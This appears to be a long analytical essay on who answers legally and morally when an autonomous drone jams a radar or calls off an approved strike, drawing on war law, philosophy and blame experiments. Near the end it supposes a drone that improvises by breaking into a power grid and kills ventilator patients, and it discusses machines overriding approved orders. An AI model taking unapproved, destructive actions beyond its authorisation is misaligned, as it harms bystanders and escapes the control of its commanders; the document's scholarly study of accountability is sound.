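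War-crimes law offers almost nothing to people harmed because a machine held back. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, explains that this law is aimed mainly at intended harm. She expects omissions to matter more in the law as people's role shrinks to supervising machines, but the omissions she describes are failures to stop an attack. Failing to carry out an attack is not a war crime, since the law of war allows a state to leave the radar alone. Her account of future cases is also a prediction, because nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

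National military law punishes people for doing too little. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* reports that Australian law requires a soldier to use "utmost exertions" to carry out orders given in operations against the enemy. American law makes it an offence to withhold practicable help from friendly troops or aircraft engaged in battle, and a court-martial can in theory impose the death penalty for it. A pilot who jammed the radar after his commander ordered him to bomb it might have to defend himself against such a charge. These offences assume that a person on the spot failed to act, but in the radar case only the drone was there.

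### If the jamming fails and the crew die

Investigators should first ask whether the strike would have been lawful. If the expected harm to the bystanders was excessive, nobody can be at fault for the drone not carrying out the strike. Investigators would still need to ask why the jamming failed and why the crew flew on without a warning.

If the strike was lawful and needed, the drone was wrong to veto it. On the invented figures used earlier, the strike had a 95% chance of disabling the radar, so it would very probably have saved the crew. But courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available beforehand. On those figures, expected deaths were 0.22 with jamming and 1.85 with the strike, so a rule that preferred jamming could be reasonable even though it turned out badly.

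The doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law does not apply to the commander here. It makes a commander liable for crimes her forces committed if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In this case, the drone is equipment, not a subordinate, and nobody under her command committed a crime.

A charge of dereliction of duty is more plausible. American prosecutors would have to prove that she had a particular duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed in it deliberately or through neglect. Her most likely failure, which has little to do with the software, was letting two people fly towards a working radar without arranging for them to turn back unless they received confirmation that it was out of action. She did this knowing that the drone might not strike and that its link might fail.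 If she did not know that the drone could jam instead of striking, the question is whether she should have found out.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, holds commanders to a stricter standard. He compares them to the captain of a U.S. Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The comparison is useful for accountability but less so for blame, because the navy can remove the captain without showing that she personally did anything wrong.

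**The operator** could not switch the drone from jamming to striking after the link failed, and the law rarely punishes people for not doing the impossible. He would be at fault only for something he did or neglected earlier, such as loading the wrong information about the radar's frequencies. Bo warns of a pattern in aviation, where studies found that pilots still got the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The drone's operator would be the easiest person to name, though he had the least control once the link failed.

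The developer's responsibility depends on what it knew and disclosed. If it told the ministry buying the system that jamming would fail one time in five, and the ministry accepted this, responsibility passes to the ministry, as Sparrow argued about acknowledged limitations. If the developer hid worse test results, it would be at fault.

Even a careless developer might avoid liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter blamed its escape hatch, which opened outwards and would not move against the water pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that built exactly the menu of options the Pentagon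 approved would therefore have a strong defence, unless it had concealed its test results.

**The officials who approved the drone** accepted the jammer's failure rate and a rule that put bystanders ahead of aircrew. The US Supreme Court's 1950 ruling in *Feres v. United States* prevents service members and their families from suing the government over injuries or deaths incident to military service. An internal inquiry could still end an official's career.

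British families would have a better chance. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court considered claims about soldiers killed or injured in Iraq, including some whom another British tank had hit by mistake. The claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better identification equipment and training. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects decisions made in battle. The court refused to extend it to decisions about equipment and training made long before the fighting, and let the claims go to trial. Deciding which options to give a drone is probably that kind of decision. The families would sue the ministry, so the officials would not have to pay personally.

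**The state.** Under international law, a state bears little responsibility for the deaths of its own aircrew. In Europe, families may be able to argue that the state failed to protect the crew's right to life, and the 2013 judgment also allowed some claims of that kind to proceed. If the crew came from a NATO ally, the ally would have no claim of its own, because NATO members have agreed to waive claims against each other for service members killed on duty.

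Families usually receive a pension or other death benefit without having to prove fault. This resembles how, according to Matthias, society spreads the cost of ordinary accidents through taxes and insurance. Families get money this way, but they do not find out whether anybody made a mistake.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* uses "liability gap" for cases where legal liability does not match moral responsibility, including those where the law holds the wrong party liable. The *Feres* rule creates such a gap. An official may deserve blame for approving a jammer that hardly worked, but the families cannot sue the government over it, and they could not have sued if a pilot had operated the jammer.

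### If the jamming works but silences the ambulances

Suppose the aircraft passes safely and the people beside the radar survive, but the jamming also prevents dispatchers in a nearby town from reaching their ambulances for nine minutes. During that time, a man who has had a heart attack dies. He was a civilian who had accepted no risk, and the jamming helped cause his death.

His death could be a war crime only if the jamming was an attack, which depends on its foreseeable effects. Even then, under the International Criminal Court's statute, prosecutors would have to show that somebody meant to attack civilians or launched the attack knowing that the harm to them would be clearly excessive, and they could not show either if nobody expected the outage.

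| Who | What could put them at fault | What stands in the way of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | She knew that the jammer could block the ambulance channel and did not weigh that risk | Command responsibility requires a crime by her forces, though dereliction is possible |
| Operator | He did not load the current list of protected frequencies | He could not stop the jamming once the link had failed |
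| Developer | It knew that the jammer affected neighbouring channels and gave no warning | Courts may reject claims that arise from combat |
| Approving officials | They never had the jammer tested near civilian radio networks | American law protects many policy decisions and combat activities from lawsuits |
| State | Its forces did not take constant care to spare civilians | The man's family may have no court that will hear them |

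The operator's missing list has a precedent. Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes how an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The gunship had taken off early without a list of protected buildings, and its video feed failed. The crew picked out a building that looked like the target, and senior officials confirmed the coordinates without checking their own list. A military investigation concluded that the attack was unintentional and not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, but nobody was prosecuted, so a trial over one death and a missing radio frequency seems very unlikely.

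The officials' failure would be harder to notice. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Smith (2022) recalls that the simulations defence consultants use to study tactics, which indirectly influence what the military teaches and buys, contained no civilians. In a simulation like that, the drone's jammer could never disrupt an ambulance service, so it would look like a harmless substitute for a strike.

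Holding the state responsible avoids the problem of finding a guilty person. International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders, and a state can break many international rules without anyone being personally to blame. But the state must have broken a rule, and the man's death alone does not prove that, because war can lawfully harm civilians. His government would have to show something more, perhaps that the state fielded the jammer without checking what else used those frequencies.

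His family would find it difficult to bring a claim themselves. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts, even for war crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. American courts are not much more promising. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the U.S. government and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. The United States later agreed to pay the families as part of a settlement with Iran, but did not accept legal liability.

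### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to save five people may leave another person to die, but may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. James Rachels disagreed in 1975. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who goes in to do the same but finds the boy already underwater and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first. Foot's supporters can answer that the wickedness of both men makes the difference between their acts hard to see, and that the difference may still matter in other cases.

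When the jamming fails and an enemy missile kills the aircrew, the drone has allowed them to die rather than killed them. This is worse than failing to save a stranger, because the crew flew towards the radar expecting the drone to deal with it. A climber who says he has the rope and then doesn't hold it can't excuse himself by saying he merely failed to help.

The ambulance case is closer to doing harm. The heart attack killed the man, but the drone stopped other people from reaching him. Jeff McMahan has argued that a person who withdraws his own help may only be letting someone die, while a person who removes protection that somebody else provided may be killing. Blocking an ambulance resembles removing somebody else's protection. If the drone had turned back, the radar would have kept working, but the drone would not have interfered with anybody's rescue. Substitution can therefore harm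 people who had nothing to do with the mission, whereas aborting the strike would only have risked allowing harm.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm applies less clearly to the official who chose the drone's rules months earlier, since writing a rule is arguably always an act. But suppose a beach manager forbids lifeguards to swim beyond a reef because the currents there are too dangerous. If a swimmer drowns past the reef, the manager has let him die but has not killed him. Likewise, an official who writes "turn back if there are civilians" arranges for the drone to withhold help, while one who writes "strike even if there are civilians" arranges for it to kill. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the official has a reason to prefer the first rule, even if somewhat more people die under it.

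But the official lacks the usual excuses for omissions. A bystander who fails to help may have panicked, had no time to think, or had no particular duty to the victim, whereas the official had months to decide, expert advice and a duty to the aircrew. Filler makes the related point that a commander who avoids a more precise AI system for the sake of "moral safety", and uses a less discriminating human process instead, accepts harm that she could have foreseen and avoided. So the distinction may affect how bad it is that the aircrew died, but the official who wrote the rule is accountable for the deaths either way.

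### Is there a gap at all?

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. If the weapon is not a moral agent, responsibility falls on the people involved, to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted differently. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other weapon. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and we may wrong it by sending it to war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy, but no present drone is close to being so.

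Robillard also worries that talk of a gap encourages designers and programmers to think they are not responsible. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), Robillard suggests borrowing two ideas from civil law. "Proximate cause" limits liability to harms closely enough connected to what a person did, and strict liability can make a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless.

Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a problem for this argument, because a child can make choices without being fully responsible for them. Robillard would have to explain why no machine could be in the same position. He doesn't have to explain this for a drone that follows a menu, because nobody has reason to call it an agent. A commenter on his 2017 post raised a more practical difficulty. Even if somebody is responsible in principle, so many people may be involved between the design of a learning machine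 and its action that nobody can work out who is responsible.

Other philosophers also think the gap argument underestimates people's part in what machines do. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. The commander in the radar case could have kept the drone on the ground or changed its conditions before launch. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. That seems to fit the case where the jamming fails, since the commander, the developer and the officials could all have contributed.

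When many people share responsibility for a death, it can look to a grieving family as if no one is responsible. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this already happens in ordinary air strikes. An analyst may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander believes she acted on good information, so each can blame someone else. Bo therefore wants the law to deal with the errors of the whole system of people and machines, instead of comparing human errors with machine errors. She is right about how such errors arise, but a court cannot imprison a system, and she leaves open how criminal law should divide the responsibility. Her proposals also concern civilians harmed in attacks, so they might help the heart patient's family if the jamming counted as an attack, but they would not help the aircrew's families.

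Filler blames any gap in responsibility on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He makes developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for using the system sensibly, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules that govern it. He says a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. This answers Sparrow's worry about unpredictable machines more directly than Robillard does, because it places the fault in the decision to send a weapon that nobody can predict. But the argument goes too far if it treats every failure as proof of negligence, because complicated machines occasionally fail in ways that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed, and unlucky officials would then be judged the same as careless ones.

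Smith accepts that there can be a real gap in individual responsibility. He imagines a drone clearing a room ahead of soldiers that wrongly identifies someone as a combatant and kills them before the commander can intervene. He thinks it would be unfair to place the whole burden on the commander, so institutions should divide the consequences. The manufacturer might compensate the victims and the commander might lose a promotion, with criminal punishment reserved for others. To find a fair division, Smith asks what rules people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the young lieutenant using the drone or the executive who sold it.

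Smith's test would probably give a sensible answer when the aircrew die, because they belong to the military system whose burdens he wants shared. For the ambulance case, the test would need to change so that the people agreeing on the rules allow for the possibility of being the heart patient, who is not part of that system. If they knew they would be soldiers, officials or executives, they might agree on rules that burdened them little and left him with nothing.

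A few philosophers would deliberately leave some responsibility gaps open. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends this for choices in which every option wrongs somebody, because handing such a choice to a machine can spare people a heavy moral burden. The choice between bystanders and aircrew might qualify. Filler thinks leaders need to feel that burden because it restrains them from violence, and he compares escaping it through AI to a "moral car wash". In the radar case, the relief would be partly an illusion, because somebody had to decide how the drone would weigh the bystanders against the crew.

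### An act nobody ordered

If the drone jams the radar because its menu specifies jamming, Robillard and Filler are right that there is no troubling gap in responsibility. People had approved the jamming in advance and knew roughly how often it would fail. If it fails about as often as expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The officials can still explain why they thought jamming was worth the risk, and the families can judge whether the explanation is good enough.

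If the detector mistook the radar's own crew for civilians, responsibility depends on how well people tested it. If they tested it inadequately, somebody is at fault, though finding out who may take a long investigation. If they tested it thoroughly and nobody could have expected the error, the case fits Robillard's category of genuine accident. Smith's approach is then more useful than searching for a culprit, because it can provide compensation and make institutions correct the software without blaming an innocent person.

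Responsibility is hardest to assign when the drone has open discretion. Suppose it is told only to protect the aircraft, and it silences the radar by breaking into the computers that run the local power grid, killing patients on ventilators. Nobody approved this or thought of it. People may still be to blame for sending a machine that could improvise in this way, and Bo's emphasis on foreseeable risk gives prosecutors some basis for arguing that. But they would be to blame for taking the risk, and they would be equally to blame if the drone had happened to choose something harmless.

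Sparrow thought relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. No person weighed the patients' lives against the aircrew's, so a court could not give the patients' relatives anyone's reasons for that choice, though it could tell them who launched the drone and order the state to pay them. Some replies to the responsibility gap trace everything back to the people who launched the machine, but this does not supply the missing reasons. The problem doesn't arise when the drone chooses jamming from a menu of options, if the people who wrote the menu considered whom the jamming might harm.

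## Whom do people blame when a machine or a human calls off a strike?

A court may clear everyone involved in a death while the victim's family and much of the public still blame somebody. Their blame can end an officer's career or a weapons programme, whether or not it is fair. Psychologists have measured how people judge a pilot or a machine that calls off a strike, and how people behave when a machine advises them to fire or hold back. These experiments cover only striking and not striking, so they leave out non-kinetic options, such as a drone jamming a radar instead of striking it.

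### The strike that endangers a child

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, adapts a story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Officers order a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child enters the blast zone. Launching may kill the child, and cancelling may let the bombing go ahead. In the study, military and legal commanders have approved the strike, and the final decision falls to a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body. Each participant read one version, in which the pilot or machine either launched the missile or cancelled the strike.

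The first study recruited 720 participants online. They said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame it deserved from 0 to 100, and explained both answers. Many refused to judge a machine, using phrases such as "merely programmed". The researchers excluded these people, most of whom had given the machine little or no blame. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. The results therefore describe only people who accept that a machine can be a moral agent.

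Of the remaining participants, 22% called the decision they had read about wrong. The table shows how that share varied.

| Decision | Called it wrong when a pilot decided | Called it wrong when a drone or AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the strike | 15% | 28% |
| Cancel the strike | 26% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. After the researchers adjusted for the general differences between the two decisions and between humans and machines, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. These figures are relative, and before the adjustment people blamed the machines about equally for either decision.

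People might think that a human has a stronger duty than a machine to stop the bombing, or they might expect the same of both but accept excuses from a pilot that they would not accept from a machine. To separate these explanations, the second and third studies asked 549 and 556 participants what the pilot or machine should do before telling them what it did. The strike should go ahead according to 83.0% of those asked about the pilot, 83.1% of those asked about the AI and 80.0% of those asked about the drone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second study compared the pilot only with the AI and found the same asymmetry in blame, this time of 9.6 points.

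Malle and colleagues conclude that people excuse a human who follows orders. A pilot who launches the strike is doing what his superiors approved, while one who cancels it is going against them. People seem less inclined to see a machine as part of the chain of command, so its orders excuse it less if it launches and count against it less if it cancels.

The third study tested this idea by changing how independent the pilot and the drone seemed. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. In another version, the pilot checked in with his commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. People blamed this pilot only 8.5 points more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, compared with over 20 points more for the ordinary pilot.

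The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The asymmetry was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect of giving the pilot authority narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants were online volunteers judging a film plot in which one child's life was weighed against a suicide bombing. A story with a crowd of bystanders and a less certain threat might have produced much less support for the strike.

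In other scenarios the pattern is reversed. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, summarise earlier research as showing that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. This may not contradict the drone studies, because in classic dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, usually nobody has been ordered to act, whereas once a strike has been approved, holding back is the choice that needs justifying.

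In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) later attributed the difference to people's ability to imagine the pilot's decision and supply his reasons themselves. People cannot do this for a machine, so it would have to communicate its reasons. On this account, people would judge the radar drone more kindly if they learned why it had jammed the radar, whereas on the earlier account they would need to learn that its commanders had authorised the jamming.

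If either account is right, people would probably blame a pilot more than a drone for jamming a radar instead of destroying it as ordered. The difference should be smaller if the pilot's orders had allowed him to choose between the two.

### Advice to strike and advice to hold back

Many armed forces intend to have a machine advise and a person make the final decision. The machine can then only recommend restraint, which does no good if people ignore the advice and can do harm if they follow it when it is wrong.

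Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible.

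| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People followed advice to hold back more readily than advice to strike. Those who had first identified enemies were more likely to change their minds than those who had first identified civilians. The researchers' statistical models imply that the first group's odds of reversing the decision about force were slightly more than twice the second group's. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill even in a simulation, which is different from trusting cautious advice more.

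This is only partly good news for anyone who wants machines to encourage restraint. The robot's advice was random, so some of the people it persuaded not to fire had correctly identified an enemy. In those trials, the advice had the effect of a mistaken veto, even though the robot could not stop anyone from firing.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their wings and tails. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In the easier trials with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.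 When the analysis includes only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

These rates are far below those in the drone experiments, probably in part because participants could check each picture against a guide instead of relying on memory. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the public.

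Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The number of trials behind it nearly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer. A true rejection rate that high would be worrying if the advice were a machine's warning about civilians.

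They do give a real case of ignored advice, the USS Vincennes. In their account, the ship's computer correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification. Pfaff reads the incident the opposite way, as the crew trusting the computer too much, so it is weak evidence about which error is more common.

How sure people are of what they see seems to matter a good deal to whether a machine sways them. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, describes experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without an AI that interpreted images. In simple situations where they trusted their own eyes, the AI made no significant difference. In the laboratory drone experiment, people who gave in to the robot had rated their initial confidence at 49%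 on average, against 66% for those who did not. An operator looking at blurred figures beside a radar would be closer to the group that gave in.

### Cadets with a moral adviser

Tossell and colleagues studied advice about values, rather than about facts such as a target's identity. Their 62 participants were American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a talking robot (41 cadets) or a human adviser (21). The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived (six million deaths) to one in which all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived (four million deaths).

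Each cadet chose an option and then received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Nearly half moved in that direction, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 moved again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

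Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group they followed the robot's advice about as often as their classmates followed a human's. Advice to spare civilians seems to have had the more lasting effect. But every cadet heard that advice second, which may explain the effect, and many were returning to a view they already held. The cadets were also weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, not deciding whether to carry out a strike.

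An experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy came closer to that choice. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They made decisions alone, with advice from an aggressive AI, and with advice from a conservative one. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

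The same researchers found a similar drop in felt responsibility among 36 cadets and officers who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*). On a scale from −100 to 100, felt responsibility averaged 75.22 without an AI and 69.11 with one, and it was also slightly lower under the shorter deadline. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, and the researchers found no effect of the AI or the deadline on that share. A six-point drop on a 200-point scale is modest, and feeling less responsible does not make an officer less accountable.

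### When people divide the blame

If a drone calls off a strike and somebody dies, the public will judge both the drone and several people. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people across three studies stories in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to harm. The settings included driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

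In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) also found that people judged humans and machines alike. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a human pilot or an AI carried it out. The general in the story had sent the aircraft to attack a factory, so the pilot could not claim to be following orders. The similar judgments fit the explanation Malle and colleagues gave for the asymmetry they found, although Kneer and Christen's result concerns wrongness, not blame.

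The trade-off that Meier and colleagues observed could mislead people about the radar case. If the jamming fails and the aircrew die, people may blame the drone for departing from its order and put less blame on the officials who approved a poor jammer. But two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, so blaming one more doesn't require blaming the other less.

In a civilian experiment, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, about 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a seven-point scale, the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with the least AI involvement to 3.87 with the most, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Some of this shift is reasonable, since the human had less authority in the version with the most AI involvement. But participants held the AI more responsible than the human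 in that version, and an AI cannot pay compensation or explain itself to an inquiry.

### What public blame can tell us

These findings cannot settle who ought to be accountable, because things that have no bearing on fault affect how people assign blame. Malle and colleagues changed how people judged a drone largely by dropping the word "autonomous". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. In one experiment, the researchers called the AI Tony and said he liked to play the guitar. A manufacturer could use similar tricks to draw blame away from itself, a danger that Kneer and Christen take from the philosopher John Danaher. They add that people may also blame a programmer or user who took every reasonable precaution.

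*Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes. That could easily happen to an operator who had four seconds to accept or reject the AI's advice.

The identity of the victims matters too. *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) tested 75 U.S. Air Force cadets and 172 students in a drone simulator without an AI. In the military version, participants learned that a missile already in flight was heading for five friendly soldiers, and they had ten seconds to redirect it towards one other person. They were less willing to redirect it towards a commander or a family member than towards a peer. The study measured choices, not blame, but the public would probably also react differently to the deaths of its own aircrew than to those of foreign bystanders.

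More than 80% of participants wanted the missile launched despite the child, but their support would not make the strike lawful. Commanders would still have to apply the rule of proportionality.

Surveys are more useful for predicting how people inside the system will behave. An officer who expects more blame for cancelling an approved strike than a machine would receive has a reason to leave doubtful cases to the machine. A ministry that expects the public to blame a machine described as "autonomous" has a reason to describe it that way. Either could happen even if the machine were worse than the officer at deciding when to hold back.

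## What arrangements would keep a person answerable?

Officers will find it harder to blame a drone for its choices if they have to sign off on what it may do before it takes off. Several proposals start with this sign-off because nobody can change a drone's choice once it has lost its communications link. Others give people duties during or after the mission.

### A directive written in advance

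Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows an idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to record which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander records what a machine may do on her behalf while nobody can reach it. Devitt bases the process on the historian Martin van Creveld's list of the functions of command. In outline, it works like this:

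1. Planners collect what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
2. They build a simulation of the area with the machine in it.
3. The commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts work through scenarios, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them.
4. They compare ways of achieving the objective, then decide which ones the machine may use and what should trigger each.
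5. They write the orders and check in simulation that the machine carries them out as intended.
6. On the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios, takes the action they prescribe and records what it did.
7. When contact returns, the commander receives the record, and planners use it to improve the next directive.

The directive would set out the system's weaknesses, the conditions it suits, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The commander who signs it would need detailed knowledge of the system, and Devitt suggests that the commander's superior should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using it.

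Devitt also wants commanders to answer for what the machine fails to do. Her example is an uncrewed vessel that comes across a stranded boat and could help, but might reveal its position by doing so. In the radar case, a commander would therefore have to sign off on "turn back" as well as "strike".

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that people can limit it to functions they are able to plan for. But a machine can stay within its orders and still misidentify a target. In her example, software identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

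Signing could also become a formality. The medical comparison is more useful here, because a patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained discussion with doctors than after a single conversation, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt argues that a commander who was given only some of the facts, to suit somebody's agenda, could not be morally responsible for what she signed. If a ministry official hid the jammer's failure rate from the commander, her signature should count against the official, because it would show what she had been led to believe.

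### The menu and the lost link

The core of such a directive would be the menu of permitted actions. For the radar mission, the commander might sign this one:

| What the drone finds after losing its link | What it does |
|---|---|
| Only the radar's crew, who have not surrendered | Destroys the radar |
| Anyone who may be a civilian | Jams the radar until the aircraft has passed, for ten minutes at most |
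| A fault in its own jammer, with possible civilians present | Turns back and tries to warn the aircraft |
| Anything else | Turns back and tries to warn the aircraft |

Many drones already fly home when they lose contact, which is sensible for a surveillance flight. For this mission it would be a poor default, because under the invented figures used earlier, turning back leads to far more expected deaths than jamming. If the jammer is broken, turning back is still better than striking. Whoever sets the default is making one of the most important decisions of the mission, though it may look like a technical setting.

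Lawyers should review the jamming as carefully as the missile, since the Article 36 review covers new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons. Approval of a jammer on a crewed aircraft should not carry over to the same jammer on a drone. If jamming blocks an ambulance channel, somebody can radio the aircraft's crew and ask them to stop, but the drone has no crew to ask. The reviewers might therefore insist on the ten-minute limit and a list of frequencies the drone must never jam. This would take time, but they could do most of it once for each menu rather than before every flight.

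No menu can cover every situation. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. The last line of the menu partly addresses this problem by stopping the drone from improvising in a situation nobody considered, though it will also cause some mistaken vetoes. Planners can find some of the gaps beforehand with the kind of wargaming software Devitt describes, which delays messages and adds errors to sensor readings. They could run the radar mission hundreds of times with bad data and see how often the drone reached the wrong line of the menu.

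### Agreeing to answer for the unforeseen

Nobody will foresee every harm. One proposal is that a person should take a "moral gambit" by knowingly agreeing beforehand to bear moral responsibility for whatever the weapon does, including what she could not foresee. She must do this voluntarily, so the responsibility cannot simply come with her rank. The armed forces must give her software that people can interpret, honest test results and a full account of the risks. A related proposal would require people in high office to accept this kind of "blank check" in return for the prestige of the office.

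The philosophers who propose the gambit would allow it only for non-lethal weapons, because a person who took it for a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. They classify weapons by purpose, which makes the radar case awkward. The drone jams the radar to avoid killing anyone, but the aircrew, who did not take the gambit, may die if the jamming fails.

Agreeing to take the blame also probably cannot make someone blameworthy. A father who promises to pay for anything his son breaks owes the money for a broken window, even though he did not break it. Such an agreement works better as a way to make someone accountable, since a person can be accountable without being to blame.

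An officer's promise to answer for a system's choices is worth having only if somebody enforces it, and the record of enforcement is poor. After the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, two generals found no grounds for punishing anyone, and the defense secretary accepted their recommendation. Armed forces could make the promise more serious by publishing the consequences it carries, such as automatic removal from post during an outside inquiry. They would also have to let officers decline without damaging their careers, because officers who can't refuse the responsibility haven't accepted it.

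### Who may overrule the machine

Arkin's design for an ethical governor, software that can block a robot's attack, includes a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, the advisor shows the operator and commander what they will be responsible for, and they must explicitly accept that responsibility before using the robot. During the mission, the operator can stop an attack that the governor has permitted or order one that it has blocked, but must accept responsibility for ordering a blocked attack.

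There is a good case for making it easier to stop a strike than to overrule the software and carry one out. A strike cannot be undone, and the law of war requires attackers to cancel one that has become unlawful. An operator who sees children beside a targeted radar should be able to stop the missile without first finding a senior officer. Overruling the software to strike should require someone with the authority to order that strike.

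That officer should also have to identify a factual mistake by the software. If she knows from another source that the figures beside the radar are dummies, for example, she can correct the software's reading and record how she knows. If she accepts that the figures are civilians and that the harm would be excessive, the software has applied the law correctly and no rank entitles her to set it aside.

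Holding back can kill people too, and if any operator may call off the strike without explanation, the aircrew's safety depends on whoever happens to be at the screen. This risk justifies demanding equal explanations afterwards. It doesn't justify requiring equal authority, which would make the operator wait for permission to stop. Jamming may affect people who were in no danger from the missile, so an operator should be able to switch from the missile to the jammer only if the commander has already authorised jamming on that mission.

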